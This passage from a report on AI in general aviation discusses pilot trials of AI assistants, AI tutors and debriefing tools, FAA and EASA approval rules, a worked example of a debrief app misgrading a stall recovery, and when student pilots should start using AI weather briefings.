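| Burns and colleagues | 26, all instrument-rated, averaging 1,228 hours | Modelled from expected workload |
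| Beach's account of the Learjet trial | 24 from a test pilot school | Measured, results unpublished |
| Wen and colleagues | 8 licensed pilots, 5 of them recreational | Measured: better workload readings, but more errors |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 airline pilots, median 2,500 hours | Measured: faster decisions in one scenario, more over-reliance in another |

The pilot flying to Oshkosh has no instrument rating and might have 120 flight hours. A low-hour pilot has more to gain from an assistant, because tasks that are routine for an airline pilot can take up all of a beginner's attention, but is probably worse at noticing its mistakes. Airline pilots who thought of the traffic at Hanover did so because they knew what happens when a large airport closes. A private pilot may not have that experience, and a student may not yet be able to read the original report.

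Trials with professional pilots may understate how much the assistant reduces private pilots' workload. They probably overstate how safe the assistant is when they test error detection. A maker can't correct for these effects by adjusting the numbers, because nobody knows how large either effect is.

Short trials are also a weak test of how pilots handle rare errors. Zhang's pilots received the bad recommendation in the last of three scenarios, within a 90-minute session and while thinking aloud for a researcher. A private pilot who makes 50 flights a year with an assistant that is wrong once in 500 briefings would see an error about once in ten years, after hundreds of correct answers. That pilot is likely to be much less alert. But pilots in a simulator are in no danger, and some people are more careful when their lives depend on it.

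Recruiting pilots with a suitable range of experience is feasible. *ATCion* (2026) compares icons with text as visual aids for understanding controllers' instructions in a virtual Cessna 172. Its participants range from early student pilots to highly experienced ones, and it uses ordinary simulator software and a consumer headset. A maker could use a similar setup to test an AI summary containing a few deliberate errors, and report results separately for pilots with under 200 hours.

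## Flight training: AI tutors, debriefing tools and simulators

Student pilots, unlike private pilots flying alone, have an instructor who may notice when an AI assistant is wrong. Students and flight schools use AI mostly on the ground, to study, plan lessons, practise radio calls and review recorded flights. Few of these uses need a regulator's approval. No published study appears to have compared how well student pilots fly when taught with AI and when taught without it.

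### Current products and the evidence for them

Sporty's, which sells an online ground school, added chatbots to its 2026 course. iPad Pilot News' *Sporty’s Pilot Training App Gets Smarter for 2026* describes ChatCFI, which answers questions with links to lessons, FAA handbooks and regulations, and ChatDPE, which plays the examiner in a mock oral exam. The links are useful because language models did worst on US regulations in the knowledge tests described earlier. Stagnito writes in *Sporty's Learn to Fly 2026 updates* that the course will make the skies safer, but this is the opinion of one student preparing for his own flight test.

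Several schools have their own systems, and Ryan, in *Sling Pilot Academy Announces Rollout of Flight Training AI*, lists tools at three of them for studying, scheduling and tracking students. *AviationLLM* (2025) adapts the open model Qwen to aviation theory and adds retrieval, because instructors are scarce and answers found online are often inaccurate. More accurate answers should help students, but a student can read a correct explanation without understanding it. One instructor, commenting on AVweb, said he watches students' faces because some say they understand when they don't.

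Debriefing tools work from recorded flights. CloudAhoy began scoring manoeuvres automatically in 2019, and its founder told General Aviation News (2019) that human instructors were "indispensable". ForeFlight's Debrief feature scores each segment of a flight from its track log. Navi uses more data, including cockpit audio and about 80 kinds of time-stamped data from Garmin avionics. The company told AIN (2026) that it had processed around 100,000 flights and that students retain only about half of what they experience in a lesson. Neither figure shows that Navi's debriefs help students remember more. In *AI Enhances Pilot Training With Supercharged Debriefings*, Butler, the president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, presents them as a supplement to the instructor's own lessons.

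Embry-Riddle students also practise radio calls with AI controllers and pilots. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic language models can be as controllers by having nine of them answer a transcript of a pilot's calls from a real flight over San Francisco Bay. In some runs the model built on its own earlier replies, and in others on the real controller's. A conversation with a student would always work the first way, where one wrong reply can lead to others. Because the pilot's calls were fixed, the test could not show how a student would react to a mistake or what the student would learn.

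Virtual instructors are the least developed of these tools. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, Guevarra, Das and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that learns manoeuvres by imitating qualified instructors, then compares a student's flying with what it would have done. It teaches only straight and level flight. Simvidence, described in Halldale's *AI Makes the Invisible More Visible in Simulator Training*, is a less ambitious tool that marks moments in a simulator session for the instructor to judge.

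### One school's results

The most specific claim comes from Thrust Flight (2026), a Texas flight school. It says its AI study platform, which adjusts lessons to each student's weak points, has cut private pilot training hours by 14% and improved first-time pass rates on the flight test by 9%. Nearly 300 students use the platform across five courses. These figures measure real training, including performance in the aircraft, so they are more useful than a satisfaction survey. But the school doesn't describe its comparison group.

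The timing alone could produce a result like this. The platform launched in November 2025, and the school announced its figures less than eight months later, on July 1. Suppose half of a school's students need 55 hours over six months and the other half need 75 hours over ten months, for an average of 65 hours. Eight months after launch, only the faster half of the students who started with the platform would have finished. Their average of 55 hours would be 15% lower than the school's usual 65, even if the software had no effect.

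The pass rate has a similar problem, and the number of students is small. If the ordinary first-time pass rate were 75% and the platform raised it to 84%, a trial would need about 310 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thrust Flight has fewer than 310 students on the whole platform, and many of them won't have taken a flight test yet.

Research on ordinary simulators offers a better model for evaluating AI instructors. Redbird's *What the Part 141 Modernization Report Could Mean for Flight Simulators* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which students in intensive simulator programmes earned private certificates in about 39% fewer aircraft hours than students trained conventionally. A 2006 study found that training in a high-level device carried over positively in 33 of 34 tasks. Redbird makes simulators, and neither study tested AI, but AI instructors should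 also be judged by how many aircraft hours students need and how well each skill carries over. The closest trial of AI guidance, the Black Hawk checklist study described earlier, did not test its pilots in an aircraft.

### Which uses need approval

A student can use any study app, and its maker can change it at any time, without approval. Approval is needed when a school wants training to count towards a certificate, either through an approved course or in an approved device.

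| Use in the United States | Who approves it | What can change without new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Study, briefing or debriefing app on a tablet | Nobody | Anything, including how it scores a flight |
| Online course at a Part 141 school | FAA, as part of the course | Minor editorial changes, if the school tells the FAA within 30 days |
| AI built into an aviation training device | FAA, as part of the device's authorization | Minor updates with minimal effect on what the device can do |
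| AI added to a Part 60 simulator | FAA qualifies the simulator | Probably tools that don't affect how it flies or its qualification |
| First solo flight | The student's instructor | Nothing, because software can't sign the endorsement |

Part 141 schools teach from FAA-approved course outlines. eCFR's *Part 141* requires training aids listed in the outline to be "accurate and relevant", and a school must apply at least 30 days before it starts using an amended course. Online courses must number each amendment by page, date and screen, and let the FAA log in to review everything that students see. An AI tutor that only picks the next lesson from a fixed library could meet these conditions. One that writes a new explanation for each student has no fixed pages to number, and an inspector can't review its text in advance. The simplest solution is to offer the generative tutor as optional study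 outside the approved course.

Aviation training devices are the modest simulators found at many small schools. To get one approved, the maker sends the FAA a guide listing every hardware and software component by version, and the FAA tries out the device. Its authorization lasts five years, according to FAA (2018) guidance that is still active. Only software the FAA has evaluated may run on the device's computer, although updates that don't change how the device appears to operate are allowed. An AI controller built into the device would therefore have to be in the guide. It is less clear what happens when the maker replaces the controller's language model, because the screens would look the same but the controller might give different instructions. The FAA tells makers to ask if they are unsure, and a maker should ask about this. A controller on a separate tablet beside the device seems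 to fall outside the rule.

The rules for full flight simulators and the more advanced training devices deal mainly with flight behaviour. eCFR's *Modifications to FSTDs* requires the operator to notify the FAA of changes intended to affect flight dynamics, performance or handling, then wait up to 21 days for an objection. An AI debriefer that only reads the simulator's data does not affect any of them.

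The FAA has demanded more evidence for simulators with headsets. Its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification with Extended Reality Systems* (2026) acknowledges that very little research has been published on how well these simulators train pilots, and recommends tests showing that they perform at least as well as conventional devices. The instructor must also be able to see the instruments and the outside view wherever the trainee is looking. The bulletin covers only certain helicopter devices, and little of it applies to AI. But its approach would suit AI instructors, which Vasile expects in future headset simulators (*How Extended Reality Could Help Shape Pilot Training*, 2026).

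There would be more room for AI instructors if more simulator time counted toward flight training requirements. An industry report proposes letting the best training devices replace up to half the flight hours in a Part 141 private pilot course. The FAA's *Notice of Request for Comment on the Part 141 Modernization Industry Recommendations* (2026) says the report is not part of a rulemaking. Halldale's *Part 141 Pilot School Modernization Initiative* (2026) estimates that a final rule could take 18 to 24 months.

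In Europe, authorities qualify simulators and approve training organisations separately. Approved organisations use training programmes accepted by their authority, while declared organisations, which mostly teach private pilots, face lighter oversight. EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* describes a new system, applying from April 30, 2028, that lists what each simulator can do and how faithfully, instead of placing it in a fixed category. The system allows for headsets and touchscreens, but EASA's description doesn't mention AI. Its new method for matching devices to training tasks applies to type ratings, the qualifications for particular aircraft, and to operators' recurrent training, so it will have little effect on beginners' training in two-seaters.

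### A misgraded stall recovery

An aeroplane stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, then adding power and climbing away. Under eCFR's *Solo requirements for student pilots*, a student must practise recovering both at the first sign of a stall and from a full stall before flying solo in a single-engine aeroplane.

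Suppose a lesson calls for a full stall, but the student lowers the nose as soon as the warning horn sounds, so the aeroplane never fully stalls. The debriefing app receives speed, altitude and pitch once a second. Because the speed fell close to the stall and rose again with only 60 feet of altitude lost, the app grades the manoeuvre "full stall recovery, 96 out of 100". A real full stall would probably have lost more altitude and received a lower grade, even though it was the assigned exercise.

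The instructor, who felt no nose drop, is the person most likely to catch this error, and a quick look at the app with the student after landing would be enough. The error is more likely to go unnoticed if the student reads the debrief at home, or if the software fills in the lesson record and a tired instructor accepts it.

The next check is the solo endorsement, which an instructor may sign only after training the student within the past 90 days and judging them proficient in the required manoeuvres. The app's score can't replace that judgement, but a new instructor who sees "full stall recovery, 96" might spend the lesson on landings instead of stalls. At a Part 141 school, a check instructor may also test the student, and cannot be the student's main instructor or the one who recommended the test. Students trained outside Part 141 might not fly with anyone independent until the final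 flight test. FLYING Magazine's *Are Student Pilots Prohibited From Doing Stalls on Solo Flights?* explains that they may practise stalls alone before then, unless their instructor has restricted it. This student could therefore be alone in the aeroplane for their first full stall.

The logbook entry would probably be just "stalls", which wouldn't reveal the mistake. The recorded pitch and speed might reveal it, and a cockpit recording would include the stall horn and anything the instructor said. Schools that want to trace such errors need to keep the raw data, the score, the app's version and the instructor's grade together. Otherwise the error can spread. FAASTeam's *Hiring AI as Your Virtual Assistant* suggests that instructors could use AI to summarise student records and verify that training requirements are met. An assistant that did this from the app's scores would report the full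 stall as complete.

Instructors misjudge manoeuvres too. Cao and Kearns found no standard, detailed way of grading student flights in Canada and wrote grade sheets for the 16 exercises in the private pilot flight test. A school could have two instructors grade 100 recorded stalls independently, then compare the app's grades with theirs. If the instructors disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the app, the app is about as consistent as they are. The school should still review every stall that both instructors failed and the app passed.

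### Should students learn with AI briefings?

Students must eventually be able to read a METAR. Instructors have to decide whether students should learn this before they start using AI briefings or learn both together.

The argument for starting early is that students will use these tools once they have a licence, so they should learn the weaknesses with an instructor beside them. Plain English also lets a beginner think about what the weather means for the flight instead of spending the whole lesson on abbreviations. PlaneWX's *AI Methodology* describes a system that retrieves weather data with conventional code and writes briefings for the pilot's level of experience, including student. Coded reports haven't made pilots thorough either. The FAA's *CFI Companion Document*, which advises instructors on teaching students to brief themselves, cites research showing that pilots often form an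 incomplete picture of the weather and forget where the hazards are and how much they could threaten the flight.

The argument for teaching raw weather reports first is that students can't check a summary unless they can read the original. The same FAA research could also support this side, since students who have to find the bad weather in the reports may better remember where it is. *AI Should Assist People, Not Replace Them* (2026), a policy from the Texas school Pilot Rise, allows AI to support flight planning but not to replace primary aviation sources. EASA lists de-skilling among its concerns.

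Neither the FAA nor the main instructor bodies appear to have taken a position on the order. The FAA Safety Team (FAASTeam) has encouraged instructors to discuss responsible uses of AI. Its *Using AI in Your Flight Training* calls for "instructor oversight" and lists overreliance among the risks. The National Association of Flight Instructors has presented a session with ForeFlight on debriefing from flight data, which is a different use.

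It seems better for students to learn to read raw reports before they use an assistant, mainly because supervised use teaches them less about its errors than supporters assume. If an assistant gets one briefing in 100 wrong and a student plans 15 flights with it, there is an 86% chance that the student never sees a mistake. Those 15 correct briefings would mostly teach the student to trust the assistant.

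The delay need not be long. A student could brief the first few flights from the original reports, writing down the ceiling, wind and runway closures. The student could then do the same from an assistant's summary in which the instructor has changed one item. A good time for this is before the student's first solo cross-country flight, when the instructor already has to review the student's planning and the weather.
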